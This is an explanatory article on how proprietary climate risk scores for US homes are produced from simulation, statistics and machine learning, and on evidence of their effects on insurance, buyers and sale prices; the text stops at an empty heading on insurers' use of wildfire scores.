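# Validating Proprietary Machine-Learning Climate Risk Scores for Homes

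## What are property climate risk scores, and who uses them?

A property climate risk score is a rating, often from 1 to 10, of the danger that flooding, wildfire, extreme heat or another hazard poses to a particular building. Private companies produce and sell scores for individual addresses across the United States, using computer models, some of which are partly learned from data. Home buyers see the scores on listing sites. Insurers buy similar ratings and estimates of expected dollar losses to help decide which homes to cover and what to charge. Banks and investors buy them to assess the property that secures their loans.

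Listings on Redfin, a large US property site, can show flood, fire, heat, wind and air quality scores from the company First Street (The Close, *Redfin Adds Weather Data to Every Listing*, 2026). Each score may link to more detail. Fortune (2024) described a home listed for $599,900 on Zillow, a competing site, with a fire score of 10 out of 10 and a heat score of 6. Clicking the fire score showed an almost 3% chance of wildfire at the home that year, 41% within 15 years and 68% within 30. Zillow has since replaced the numbers on its own pages with a link to First Street's.

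An insurer looking up the same address may get a quite different record from another company. One common source is FireLine, a wildfire product from the insurance data company Verisk. Verisk lists the fuel (burnable vegetation) on and around each property, the slope, the road access and a wildfire hazard score. That score runs from 0 to 30, according to Verisk's *Wildfire Risk Report 2025* (2025), and a separate rating from 0 to 4 covers the danger of fire spreading between buildings. A First Street score of 10 cannot be converted by formula into a FireLine score.

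Accounts differ on whether insurers use the listing-site numbers. The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Wildfire risk score transparency* tells homeowners that insurers do not use them in underwriting, the decision whether and on what terms to cover a home. But Daryl Fairweather, Redfin's chief economist, said at the Brookings Institution's public discussion *How Can Climate Risks Be Included in Real Estate Values?* (2026) that First Street supplies data to many of the major home insurers. Both statements could be true, since a company can buy First Street's data without pricing individual policies on it. The best evidence so far favours the regulator. In *Model Risk in Physical Risk Models* (2026), Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and Wylie, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, examined about 9.5 million home insurance policies. They found that premiums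 followed the loss estimates of another company, CoreLogic (now Cotality), and mostly did not follow First Street's. They tested hurricane wind and wildfire but not flood, because ordinary home insurance excludes flood.

### The basic terms, applied to one house

This example uses an invented house and invented numbers. The house is in California, has one storey, and would cost $250,000 to rebuild. It stands on a concrete slab, with a creek behind it and brush-covered hills beyond.

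A peril is a kind of event that can cause loss, here a flood or a wildfire. The hazard is the physical intensity of that peril at the property, such as the depth of floodwater. Exposure means the buildings and values that lie where a hazard can reach them, so a house on a ridge high above a creek has no exposure to the creek's floods. Vulnerability is how much damage a building suffers at a given intensity. A house on stilts is less vulnerable to flooding than one on a slab. These distinctions follow *A Risk Professional's Guide to Physical Risk Assessments* (2025), a comparison of 13 data vendors by the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP).

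Dusseau (2025) notes in *Catastrophe Models, State Regulation, and the National Flood Insurance Program* that records of hurricanes and disaster losses are largely limited to roughly the past 50 years. That is too short a period to show what a rare flood would do at one address, so catastrophe models rely on simulation. The modeller generates a large set of possible events, calculates the hazard each would produce at the house, and applies a damage function, which is a curve that converts hazard intensity into the share of the building's value lost.

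Suppose the modeller simulates 10,000 years and floodwater reaches the house in 100 of them. In 80 of those years the water stands one foot above the floor, and the damage function gives a loss of 20% of the building's value, or $50,000. In the other 20 it stands four feet above the floor, and the loss is 50%, or $125,000. Providers can calculate most of the quantities they sell from these figures.

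The annual probability of a flood at the house is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The return period is the inverse of that probability, 100 years. A "100-year flood" therefore means a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year, and two can come in successive years. The four-foot flood has an annual probability of 0.2% and a return period of 500 years.

Over a mortgage the chances accumulate. If the annual probability is *p*, the chance of a dry year is 1 − *p*. If the years are independent of one another, the chance of *n* dry years in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one flood is whatever remains:

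**Cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n***

For the house by the creek, this is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. An archived federal guide for homeowners, *Defining flood risks*, gives the same figure for a 30-year mortgage. Over a century, the chance rises to about 63%.

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same every year. Providers that build climate change into their models drop that assumption, as the Zillow listing shows. A constant 3% a year would give 37% after 15 years and 60% after 30, but the listing showed 41% and 68%. Those totals require the annual chance to rise, averaging about 4% over the second 15 years.

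Return periods can also describe losses across a whole region, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Verisk estimates that California has a 1-in-35-year frequency of insured losses at least as large as those from an event like the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. This is not an estimate of how often fire will reach any one house.

Average annual loss (AAL) combines probability with damage. It is the total loss over all the simulated years divided by the number of years:

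**AAL = (80 × $50,000 + 20 × $125,000) ÷ 10,000 = $650**

The $650 is a starting point for a price. It is a poor forecast of next year's repair bill because the owner loses nothing in 99 years out of 100. Insurers often express it as a burn rate, the AAL per $1,000 of coverage, which for this house is $2.60 if the owner insures the full $250,000. Dusseau explains that the insurer arrives at a premium by adding an expense load for the cost of running the business and a risk load for profit and for the capital that a catastrophic year would consume.

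### Maps, dollar estimates and scores

A hazard map, a loss estimate and a 1-to-10 score can all be labeled "flood risk", but they describe different things about a house.

The best-known hazard map in the United States is the flood map that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issues for regulation and insurance. Its main category is the Special Flood Hazard Area, which FEMA's *Flood Zones* defines as the land that a flood with a 1% annual chance would cover. If FEMA's engineers agree with the imaginary modeller about the creek, the house lies inside this area. An owner there with a mortgage from a federally regulated lender must buy flood insurance. The owner cannot learn from the zone alone what a flood would cost.

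First Street's flood score, the Flood Factor, rises with the chance that at least one inch of water will reach the building in the next 30 years, and with the likely depth. According to First Street's *How is my Flood Factor calculated?*, a 30-year chance of 6% means a score of at least 2, 26% means at least 4, 80% means at least 5, and 99% means at least 6. The house by the creek therefore scores at least 4. Converted to constant annual chances with the formula above, the thresholds are roughly 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 14%, so equal steps in the score represent very different steps in probability.

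If the owner raises the house by three feet, the one-foot flood wets the foundation but does no damage indoors. The four-foot flood stands one foot above the new floor and costs $50,000 instead of $125,000. The AAL drops from $650 to $100. The score does not change, because water still reaches the building as often and as deep as before.

| Product | The house today | After raising it three feet |
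|---|---|---|
| Hazard map (FEMA flood map) | Inside the 1% zone | Inside the 1% zone |
| Loss estimate (AAL) | $650 a year | $100 a year |
| Score (Flood Factor) | 4 or higher | Unchanged |

First Street's *How are flood damage estimates and Flood Factor scores related?* makes the same point with a raised home that has a high Flood Factor and low expected damage. Neither figure is wrong, but a buyer who reads the score as a measure of likely cost will misjudge this house, as will an analyst who checks scores against repair bills without allowing for the difference.

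Wildfire scores are harder still to compare. The chance that fire damages a house is the chance that a fire arrives multiplied by the chance that it then causes damage, and providers differ in which of these they score. The probabilities on the Zillow listing were for a fire arriving. Verisk mostly describes FireLine as the likelihood of damage if a wildfire reaches the property, although the California pages of the same report describe it as a level of exposure to wildfire hazard. Cotality's main wildfire score runs from 5 to 100 and covers the natural hazard without accounting for buildings or protective work, according to the company's *The Wildfire Suite for Holistic Catastrophe Risk Management* (2026). ZestyAI sells a machine-learning model, Z-FIRE, that predicts both whether a fire will arrive and how vulnerable the structure is, according to Carrier Management (2026). A house with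 dry brush up to its walls, in a valley that seldom burns, could score badly on one of these scales and well on another.

### Who makes the numbers and who buys them

First Street is the provider home buyers are most likely to encounter. It began as a nonprofit foundation and put its flood scores online for free in 2020. According to Amornsiripanitch and colleagues, its customers now include Redfin, Zillow and government agencies such as FEMA.

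Insurers buy mainly from other companies. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues describe CoreLogic's loss estimates as widely used by banks and insurers. CoreLogic, now called Cotality, also sells insurers a full catastrophe model alongside its scores. Verisk offers a wildfire catastrophe model alongside its FireLine score, so an insurer may get both a score and an average annual loss for the same house from one vendor. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that ZestyAI's customers include the California FAIR Plan, the state's insurer of last resort.

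The federal government is a large customer too. FEMA publishes the official flood map, but the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) relies on private models to set its premiums under a plan called Risk Rating 2.0. FEMA's *Risk Rating 2.0 Methodology and Data Sources* (2021) shows that the plan's actuaries used AALs from the flood modelling firm KatRisk, from AIR (now Verisk) and from CoreLogic, along with two models built by FEMA's contractors. The credit rating company Moody's entered the field in 2021 by buying the catastrophe modeller RMS. FEMA uses the RMS model, along with those of Verisk and KatRisk, when it buys reinsurance (insurance for insurers), according to *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, 2026), a paper whose numerical results are under review for correction.

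Jupiter Intelligence and XDI, which are less familiar to homeowners, sell projections of physical risk to banks, investors and other companies that hold many properties. Both took part in GARP's study, as did First Street and Moody's. Among the study's 13 vendors, average annual loss (AAL) was the most common financial output, and hazard scores were more common than maps.

### Why private scores grew up beside the official maps

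Michael Grimm, then a senior FEMA official, told the Washington Post in 2022 that the agency's official flood maps "do not forecast flooding" and do not cover every hazard, as quoted by The Journalist's Resource. When First Street released its model, it counted 14.6 million properties with at least a 1% annual chance of flooding, about 1.7 times as many as FEMA's zones contained. First Street Foundation's *The First National Flood Risk Assessment* (2020) attributes most of the difference to flooding from heavy rain, sea level rise and streams without gauges. FEMA had also not finished its maps in some western states. The ratio doesn't show which map is right, and First Street calculated it while introducing a new product.

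British bank supervisors began setting expectations on climate risk in 2019, and many lenders and investors had no experts in the subject, so they turned to outside vendors, according to GARP. Vendors' simulations appealed to insurers because they covered rare events missing from the insurers' own claims records. Cotality, which sells such simulations, argues that a company relying only on past losses would not have anticipated the Tubbs and Camp fires, which struck northern California in 2017 and 2018. Past losses are indeed a poor guide to rare events, which also makes it hard to check the simulations against the past.

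### What would justify relying on a score?

Fairweather told the Brookings Institution audience that Redfin chose First Street because it "had a viable product before anyone else" and employed reputable climate scientists. She did not mention a comparison of accuracy and doubts that one is possible. She considers any forward-looking score "unfalsifiable" because even when a storm hits a home that one model had rated as riskier, the hit may be a fluke.

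She is close to right about a single house, since thirty years by the creek without a flood are compatible with a 1% annual chance of flooding. Her argument is much weaker for large groups of houses. Among 10,000 homes that a provider rates at 1% a year, about 100 should flood in an average year. If the average over many years and river basins turned out to be 500, or 5, the ratings would be wrong.

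Every provider should be able to justify relying on its score for a particular home. Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University who studies this market, told The Journalist's Resource that the projections may be useful for a whole municipality or for certain hazards, but that people should be very cautious about basing a financial decision, such as a 30-year mortgage, on the score for one address. The amount of proof needed also depends on how the score is used. A buyer who responds to a high flood score by asking about drainage and insurance loses little if the score is wrong. When an insurer declines to renew a policy because of a wildfire score, the homeowner bears the consequences of any error.

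## How is a score produced, and which parts are learned from data?

To produce a score, the provider locates the building, simulates hazard events, estimates how intense each would be at the building, adjusts for future climate, and converts the result into a score. A provider that also sells loss estimates applies a damage function and computes an average annual loss (AAL).

Some of this work is physical simulation, in which a computer solves equations for how water or fire moves. Some is statistics, in which the modeller chooses a formula and fits it to past records. Some is machine learning, in which an algorithm determines the form of the relationship as well as fitting it, often using many variables. The line between statistics and machine learning is not sharp, but the best-known scores are fairly easy to classify. First Street's flood and wildfire scores are mostly physical simulation,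 with statistics supplying many of the inputs. Its heat score is mostly statistical. ZestyAI's wildfire score, Z-FIRE, is mostly machine learning. CoreLogic's loss estimates come from a catastrophe model, which is much closer to First Street's approach than to ZestyAI's.

### From an address to a depth of water

Flood is the easiest peril to follow because First Street has published its method. First Street locates each building by looking up records. *First Street Foundation Flood Model and Data Availability* (Kaminski, 2021) lists the sources as the property data company LightBox for lot boundaries, and Mapbox and Microsoft for building outlines. First Street then takes the greatest water depth at the edge of the building's outline, or the depth at the centre of the lot if no outline is available. A geocoding error, which places the address at the wrong coordinates, affects every later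 step.

The next step is to decide which floods to simulate. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues explain that each simulated event in a catastrophe model has a likelihood and a path across the map. First Street's original flood model used a simpler method for inland flooding, which Bates and colleagues (2020) describe in *Combined Modeling of US Fluvial, Pluvial, and Coastal Flood Hazard*. They estimated how much water would arrive in floods with return periods of 5, 20, 100, 250 and 500 years, and simulated each of those floods across the country.

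The team estimated the amount of water statistically. For rainfall, they used government tables of how much rain falls in storms of a given length and rarity. For rivers, they used annual peak flows from 6,902 gauges. Most streams have no gauge, and few gauges have run long enough to record a 100-year flood, so the team pooled the records. They estimated the size of a typical annual flood from gauges in the same river system, and the ratio between a typical flood and a rare one from a much wider pool.

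Bates and colleagues checked these flows against government estimates at 1,095 gauging stations. The average error was 25% for the 5-year flow and 47% for the 100-year flow. They consider this reasonable, since estimates made directly from a gauge can also be well off when the record is shorter than the return period. Still, these errors are already in the flows before the model starts to simulate flooding.

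A physical simulation program called LISFLOOD-FP then divides the land into squares about 30 metres across and solves a simplified form of the shallow water equations to calculate how water moves between them. The simulation requires the capacity of each river channel, but no country has a consistent national survey of its river beds, so the modellers infer each channel's depth from an assumption about how often the river fills its banks.

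A 30-metre square can hold a house, its garden and part of the street. Running the simulation on 3-metre squares would separate them, but the 30-metre version took about two months on a server with 2,000 processor cores. Bates and colleagues estimate that the 3-metre version would take more than 160 years on the same equipment.

The team then downscales the result, which means converting it to a finer resolution. During a typical flood the water surface is nearly flat across 30 metres, but the ground beneath it may not be, so the team lays the simulated water surface over a detailed elevation map and subtracts the height of the ground. If the water surface is 102 feet above sea level, a house on ground at 101 feet gets one foot of water and its neighbour at 103 feet stays dry. This step is geometry, and no part of it is learned from data. It depends on a good elevation map and on the water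 surface being as flat as the team assumes.

First Street also accounts for flood defences. Its database holds more than 23,000 levees, sea walls, pumps and similar features. According to Kaminski's presentation, the model assumes that each one protects up to its documented design standard. It therefore treats a levee in poor repair as sound unless the documents record its condition.

First Street has since changed its simulation program. *Cloud-scalable Global Climate-driven Flood Modeling using the HEC-RAS 2D Engine* (Gomez, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a new global model that runs HEC-RAS, the US Army Corps of Engineers' hydraulic program. According to *First Street 2026 Predictive Flood Model* (2026), a help page from PVcase, a software company that uses the data, the same framework now supplies First Street's US model at 10-metre resolution and replaces the previous national one.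 The flood depths still come from physical simulation. Gomez and colleagues mention machine learning only as a help in generating hydrographs, the curves that show how a river's flow rises and falls during a flood.

### Learned shortcuts

Some researchers use machine learning to reduce the computing time that simulation requires. They run a slow physical model for a limited number of storms, then train a faster model, called an emulator or surrogate, to reproduce its output. They can then use the emulator for storms they never simulated with the physical model.

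*A Multi-Tiered Bayesian Network Coastal Compound Flood Analysis Framework* (2025) describes a surrogate model trained on water levels that HEC-RAS simulated for combinations of storm surge, rain and river flow in southern Louisiana. The researchers tested the surrogate by tenfold cross-validation, training it on nine-tenths of the simulated data, predicting the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every tenth had been left out once. A good result shows that the surrogate reproduces HEC-RAS but is no evidence that HEC-RAS reproduces real floods, and the researchers had not separately validated the version of HEC-RAS they adapted. An accuracy figure for a surrogate could refer to either comparison, so readers need to know which one was made.

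Developers can also learn downscaling from data by fitting a model to places that have both a coarse and a fine map, then applying it where only the coarse map exists. A related approach estimates a range of possible fine-scale depths from the coarse simulation. *Probabilistic Downscaling for Flood Hazard Models* (2025) tests one such method on three recent floods and a hypothetical one. Each simulation in the paper took 2 to 9 minutes on a 10-metre grid and 24 minutes to 7 hours on a 5-metre grid. A provider that wants thousands of simulated floods therefore has a strong incentive to simulate them on the coarser grid and downscale the results.

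### Adjusting for future climate

Global climate models use grid cells about 100 kilometres across, according to *Modeling extreme events in a changing climate* (Kearns, 2025), a presentation by First Street's chief science officer. Kearns calls it risky to draw conclusions about local risk directly from their output. Modellers first downscale the output, either statistically, using past observations to correct the climate model and add detail, or dynamically, by running a finer physical model inside the coarse one.

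Bates and colleagues used 21 climate models that NASA had already downscaled statistically to cells of about 25 kilometres. They then calculated change factors. For example, if heavy rain in a cell was 10% more intense in the simulated climate of 2040–2060 than in that of 1980–2000, they raised the historical rainfall figures there by 10% and reran the flood simulation.

The change factors are less reliable for rare floods because each period contained only 20 years of daily rainfall from each climate model, too few to show how a 100-year storm will change. In most of the country, the team therefore measured the change in the 98th percentile of rainfall. In hurricane-prone areas, they could use the 10-year storm because they had added 55,000 years of simulated hurricane seasons. In both cases, the projected change in a 100-year flood is based on the change in much more common rainfall.

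The choice of emissions scenario also affects the score. The original model assumed a middle scenario in which emissions stabilise. Kearns lists low, middle and high scenarios among the company's current inputs.

### From depth to dollars

To estimate damage, the modeller needs to know how high the water stands above the lowest floor. *Climate change, riverine flood risk and adaptation for the conterminous United States* follows the usual procedure, starting from First Street's flood depths. The researchers subtracted the first-floor height from each depth. They then chose a damage function for the class of building from Hazus, FEMA's loss estimation software, and multiplied the resulting fraction by the building's replacement cost.

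The choice of curve depends on the house. FEMA's *Inland Consequences Methodology* uses the building's type and use, floor area, number of storeys and foundation, along with the kind of flooding. Howard Botts, Cotality's chief scientist, similarly told Bloomberg, in remarks that FlowingData reproduces, that a modeller has to know about the foundation, the basement and the height of the first floor.

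Damage functions come from past losses and from engineering. First Street started with the Army Corps' records of depth and damage. Kearns says it has since worked with the engineering firm Arup to infer where a building's vulnerable parts, such as wiring, flooring and insulation, are likely to be, and therefore what a given depth of water would ruin.

Much of a large claims dataset can be unusable. *New insights into US flood vulnerability revealed from flood insurance big data* starts with 2,085,015 federal flood insurance claims, of which only 976,363 had usable figures for damage, property value and water depth. It then focuses on single-storey houses without basements, a common type.

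At this stage, machine learning often fills gaps in the property records. According to First Street's *Flood Damage Methodology*, where LightBox has no data on a building, algorithms estimate the missing details from the property's known characteristics and from nearby homes. Software can also measure floor heights in street-level photographs, and tree-based models can estimate them for houses that the photographs miss. An owner who sees a loss estimate usually cannot tell which facts about the house were recorded and which were estimated by an algorithm.

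One such fact can dominate the result. Take a house worth $300,000 that loses nothing in the 20-year flood, 10% of its value in the 100-year flood and 30% in the 500-year flood. With only three simulated floods, instead of thousands of simulated years, a modeller has to fill in the ones between. *Flood risk assessment for residences at the neighborhood scale by owner/occupant type* sets out the method that Hazus uses: join the known losses by straight lines, and hold the loss constant beyond the rarest flood. Written as a formula, with *p* for each flood's annual probability and *L* for its loss:

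**AAL = (*p*₂₀ − *p*₁₀₀) × (*L*₂₀ + *L*₁₀₀)/2 + (*p*₁₀₀ − *p*₅₀₀) × (*L*₁₀₀ + *L*₅₀₀)/2 + *p*₅₀₀ × *L*₅₀₀**

The annual probabilities are 5%, 1% and 0.2%. Suppose the house has a raised floor, so it loses nothing in the 100-year flood and 15% in the 500-year flood.

| Floods | Chance per year | Average loss, ordinary floor | Share of AAL | Average loss, raised floor | Share of AAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
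| Between 20-year and 100-year | 4% | $15,000 | $600 | $0 | $0 |
| Between 100-year and 500-year | 0.8% | $60,000 | $480 | $22,500 | $180 |
| 500-year and rarer | 0.2% | $90,000 | $180 | $45,000 | $90 |
| **Total** | | | **$1,260** | | **$270** |

The water is the same in both cases. If the provider doesn't know that the floor is raised, its estimate is almost five times too high.

The straight lines between the simulated floods also affect the total. Almost half of the $1,260 comes from floods between the 20-year and the 100-year, none of which the modeller has simulated. If damage begins only at the 50-year flood, that part falls from $600 to $150 and the total falls to $810. Two providers could agree on all three simulated floods and still produce totals that differ by about a third because they joined the points differently.

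### Wildfire: simulated fires

Wildfire modellers have no equivalent of the river gauge. In *Wildfire Risk Indices & the Built Environment*, Thompson, Young and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 150 models, reports and studies and selected 59 models for closer study. Some simulate how fire spreads through vegetation or a community. Others use statistical patterns in which buildings past fires destroyed, without simulating fire, and others rate only how easily a building ignites. Many combine these methods. The inventory leaves out proprietary models because their owners conceal how they work, so it covers few of the products that insurers buy.

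First Street's wildfire model simulates fires, as Kearns, Saah and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Construction of Probabilistic Wildfire Risk Estimates for Individual Real Estate Parcels*. They mapped the vegetation of the lower 48 states in 30-metre squares and started simulated fires in places where real ones had begun between 1992 and 2018. For each fire they drew weather at random from the years 2011 to 2020, and an open-source program called ELMFIRE simulated up to seven days of its spread. They repeated this more than 100 million times. A square's burn probability comes from how often it burned across all the simulations. The model also records flame length and where embers land.

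First Street uses machine learning to fill a gap in the government's fuel map. The map treats most built-up land as unable to burn, so simulated fires would stop at the edge of town. First Street's team trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on 549 past fires that had reached the edges of communities. The model assigns each built-up square at a community's edge the kind of vegetation that would let fire cross it realistically. On data held back from training, it chose the right category about 72% of the time. CarbonPlan, a nonprofit research group, fills the same gap in its open model of California by spreading burn probabilities from surrounding vegetation into developed land. First Street's fuel map doesn't count houses as fuel, so it leaves out some of the danger of fire spreading between them.

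Seemingly small modeling choices can determine the results for a whole state. To account for firefighting, the team used only the starting points of past fires that grew beyond 100 acres. Rhode Island had no such fire from 1992 to 2018, so every property in the state got a burn probability of zero.

The climate adjustment is simpler than the one for flood. The team changed temperature, humidity and rainfall to match projections for around 2052, but kept winds and vegetation as they are today. They think the result underestimates what climate change could do.

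### Wildfire: models trained on past losses

ZestyAI replaces most of this chain with models trained on past fires and claims. Z-FIRE, which the California FAIR Plan has used since 2021, draws on more than 2,000 historical wildfires, according to Insurance Journal. The company describes separate scores for the chance that a wildfire reaches the building and for the building's vulnerability (ZestyAI, 2025).

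Both scores depend on learned models, and so do some of their inputs. Computer vision software extracts features from aerial photographs, such as the vegetation close to the house and the cleared space around it. For other perils, the company also uses photographs to assess the condition of the roof, looking for discoloration, patches and debris. If the software mistakes a shadow for a shrub, the next model's input will include a shrub that isn't there.

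That next model is a gradient-boosted machine, which consists of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts houses by a few simple tests, such as whether the slope is steep and whether brush grows near the walls. The algorithm builds the trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model can capture combined effects that a simple formula would miss. For example, a steep slope might matter much more under dense brush than on bare ground.

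ZestyAI's *Z-FIRE Was Built for This* (2025) lists more of the inputs. Those for the first score include climate, terrain, past fires, fuel type, and distance to areas where firefighters are likely to struggle. The second score also uses the density of buildings around the house. Z-FIRE can therefore reflect the risk of fire spreading between houses without simulating it, as long as dense neighbourhoods in the training data burned more often.

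ZestyAI's models for hail and wind work similarly. Without simulating storms, its combined storm model predicts how often a home will have a claim and what share of the insured value the claim will cost. With invented figures of 2% a year and 5% of $300,000, the expected annual loss is $300.

ZestyAI presents training on real claims, rather than simulations, as an advantage. It is one, because a learned model that predicts losses badly will do badly on its own training data, while a simulation can be used for years without being compared with actual claims. But the number of claims overstates how much a model can learn from them, because thousands of houses that burn in one fire share the same wind, dry season and overstretched fire crews. For many questions the relevant count is the 2,000 fires, only some of which reached a town. A learned model is also weakest in conditions outside the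 historical record, where a simulation is most useful.

The company says its models are transparent because standard tools can show how much each feature contributed to a score. Those tools can't show whether removing a tree would make the house safer or only improve its score.

### Heat: a temperature without a repair bill

A heat score takes fewer steps to produce. First Street's *The methodology behind the model used by Heat Factor* describes a spatial temperature model, which estimates how a location's immediate surroundings affect how hot it gets. *Data sources used to determine Heat Factors* lists inputs including statistically downscaled climate projections, land cover, elevation and surface water. The model produces estimates at 30-metre resolution for the current year and 30 years ahead (First Street Foundation, 2022). Houses on the same street will often share one estimate, whatever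 their insulation or air conditioning.

First Street's *Heat damages explained* describes the consequences of heat in terms of runs of hot days and days above 70°F, when the company recommends air conditioning. The heat model has no damage function like the one for flood, because heat rarely seriously damages a house.

### Turning an estimate into a score

In the final step, the provider divides a continuous quantity, such as a temperature or a probability, into bands. This is a fairly arbitrary design decision.

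The heat score shows the effect most clearly because it depends on temperature alone. First Street's *How is my Heat Factor calculated?* gives the bands, which apply to average high temperatures now and in 30 years. A home below 80°F scores 1. The bands for scores 2 to 7 are each three degrees wide, 8 runs from 98°F to 104°F, 9 runs from 104°F to 110°F, and anything hotter scores 10. Homes at 97.9°F and 98.1°F therefore score 7 and 8, although the difference is too small to feel, while homes at 98.1°F and 103.9°F both score 8.

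First Street's Flood Factor combines the chance of flooding with its depth. A property scores 1 if the chance of water reaching the building stays below 0.2% in every year analysed. For other properties, a grid of likelihood and depth determines the score. A house with a 27% chance of flooding over 30 years and one with a 79% chance both score at least 4. Expected depth may give the two houses different scores, but then a reader can't tell whether the higher score means more frequent or deeper flooding.

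The same number or word can also stand for different chances under different perils. First Street's *Heat Factor* labels its ten scores from "minimal" for a 1 to "extreme" for a 9 or 10, with "minor" for a 2 and "major" for a 5 or 6. The company's flood page uses the same words. For wildfire, Kearns and colleagues call a chance above 6% over 30 years "major", and they found 10.2 million properties in that group. For flood, a 6% chance guarantees only a 2. A buyer comparing a "major" wildfire rating with a "minor" flood rating could therefore be looking at equal probabilities. Using different cut-offs makes some sense, since a wildfire can destroy a house and an inch of water at the wall may do nothing, but the buyer would have to know the cut-offs to see this.

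The bands also don't show how uncertain the provider's estimate is. Two homes with an estimated 30% chance of flooding over 30 years can get the same score even if the plausible range is 10% to 60% for one and 28% to 32% for the other. The flood data that First Street sold in 2021 included uncertainty ranges, according to Kaminski's list, along with separate probabilities for three water depths and projections for five return periods.

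## How much do scores affect premiums, lending and home sales?

Home buyers see scores without the uncertainty behind them, and some act on the scores. The effect of a score is hard to measure because the danger itself may make a home sell slowly, cost more to insure and score high. To isolate the score's effect, researchers have to compare people who saw it with people who didn't, or homes that are about equally dangerous but have different labels. They have done both for flood scores. Insurers' use of scores is easier to trace, at least in California, where companies file their pricing formulas publicly. There is little evidence on mortgage lenders.

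### Redfin's experiment

When Redfin introduced flood scores, it ran a randomized experiment on 17.5 million users between October 2020 and early January 2021. About half saw First Street's flood score and the home's chance of flooding over 30 years, about two-thirds of the way down each listing. The rest saw the same listings without this information. Redfin didn't tell users or sellers about the experiment, and nobody could filter a search by score.

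Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues (2024), in *Expecting Climate Change*, followed these users from their searches to their offers and purchases. (Fairweather works for Redfin, and one of her three co-authors is a contractor there.) On average, the scores had no detectable effect on the homes people viewed. But among registered users who had been looking mostly at homes with severe or extreme flood scores, those who could see the scores went on to view homes with flood scores 4.7% lower, relative to the control group. By the ninth week the difference had grown to about 12%. These users kept looking at homes of similar size and price, but in neighbourhoods less convenient for cycling.

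The effect on bids was larger and much less certain. Seeing the scores did not change how likely users were to make an offer. But among users who had been browsing high-risk homes, those who saw the scores bid on homes with flood scores 57% lower than the control group's. The standard error is about 20 percentage points, so the true reduction could plausibly be less than 20%. The reduction for completed purchases was similar, at 59%.

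To estimate the effect on prices, the researchers used the fact that, by chance, some homes attracted more viewers from the group that saw scores. Across all homes sold, they found no significant effect on sale prices relative to asking prices. But for high-risk homes away from the waterfront, they estimate that showing the score to every Redfin viewer, instead of none, would lower the price by $6,800, or 1.7%. For high-risk homes outside FEMA's high-risk zones, the estimated drop was $5,300. They found no significant effect for waterfront homes or homes inside the FEMA zones, and suggest that buyers already knew about the danger there.

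The paper also estimates a much larger fall, of about $85,000, or 21%, if every buyer in the market had the scores. The researchers extrapolated this figure from the experiment, which reached at most 8% of buyers because Redfin had about a fifth of the market and enrolled about 40% of its users. They multiplied the effect by 12.5, assuming that it grows in proportion to the share of buyers who have the scores.

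Most of the headline results come from subgroups, which raises the question of when those subgroups were chosen. The researchers had a reason to expect the largest effects where the scores gave buyers new information, and they corrected the search and offer results for multiple comparisons. But Metcalfe's registry entry, *Expecting Climate Change* (2024), dates from well after the trial ended, so it can't show that they chose the subgroups in advance.

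Even with these reservations, the experiment is good evidence that the displayed score changes what some buyers do. Redfin assigned users to the two groups at random, so differences in danger between homes can't explain the result. The experiment is not evidence that the scores were accurate, because buyers couldn't check them and would presumably have responded in much the same way to wrong ones.

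### The effect of a single label

A later study, *The Price and Distributional Impact of Flood Risk Disclosure* (Billings, Calder-Wang and Liu, 2026), also isolates the label's effect, by comparing homes on either side of the cut-off between "severe" (a flood score of 8) and "extreme" (9). Homes just above and just below the cut-off face nearly the same danger, so a price gap that appears there after listing sites begin to show scores is probably due to the label. Homes labelled "extreme" sold for 3.3% less and stayed on the market a week longer.

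The paper covers more than 25 million sales from 2016 to 2024, according to Altiorem's summary, *The price and distributional impact of flood risk disclosure*. The summary reports no significant price gap at the cut-off from 2016 to 2019, before the sites displayed scores. This makes it unlikely that some other difference between the two groups of homes explains the result.

The 3.3% is the effect of one step up the scale, not the whole effect of a high score, so it neither contradicts nor supports Redfin's 21%. The two studies seem to disagree about where scores matter. Redfin's price effect came from homes away from the water, while Billings and colleagues found a fall of 11% for coastal homes and little response inland. Differing definitions may explain some of this, since Redfin's waterfront category includes lakes and rivers. Both studies found effects outside FEMA's flood zones, where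 buyers are most likely to learn something new from a private score.

### What Zillow's sales figures can show

Zillow reported larger differences than either study. Its *Homes with Extreme Climate Risk Face Slower Sales, Bigger Discounts* compared homes with flood scores of 9 or 10 with homes scoring 1 or 2. Of the homes listed in June 2024, 52% of the high-risk group had sold by March 2025, compared with 71% of the low-risk group. The high-risk homes that sold took a median of 31 days to find a buyer, compared with 19 days for low-risk homes. They typically sold for 6% below the original asking price, compared with 3%. The gap was smaller for wildfire, with high-risk homes 8% less likely to sell.

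The Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* against First Street cites the 52% and 71% as confirmation that the scores affect the market. The figures can't confirm this, mainly because of the dates. Zillow began showing scores on 26 September 2024 (Botros 2024, *Home listings now come with their climate risks*). By then, at least half of the high-risk June listings that would find a buyer had already found one. Some of those buyers could have seen scores on other sites. But Zillow found that high-risk homes had been less likely to sell since at least 2018, two years before First Street put its flood scores online for free, so something other than a public score must have caused the early gap.

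Several factors could explain why a smaller share of high-risk homes sold. Buyers may know that a street floods, or may struggle to find affordable insurance. The high-risk homes also had a 22% higher median asking price. Sales varied by state too. In Florida only 56% of low-risk homes had sold, barely more than the national figure for high-risk homes, while in New Jersey 70% of high-risk homes had sold. If high-risk listings are concentrated in slow markets such as Florida's, the national comparison will exaggerate the effect of risk. Location would not explain the whole difference, because high-risk homes also sold less often within Florida, by 21 percentage points, and within New Jersey, by 11.

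Zillow also found that the flood gap had widened in recent years. Displayed scores may have contributed, but insurance also became more expensive over the same period. Keys and Mulder (2024) studied more than 74 million premiums from 2014 to 2024 and found that the effect of disaster risk on premiums doubled. They estimate that higher premiums reduced home price growth by more than $40,000 in the most exposed zip codes. A score that an insurer buys privately can therefore lower a home's sale price by raising the premium, even if no buyer sees the score.

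### How insurers use wildfire scores

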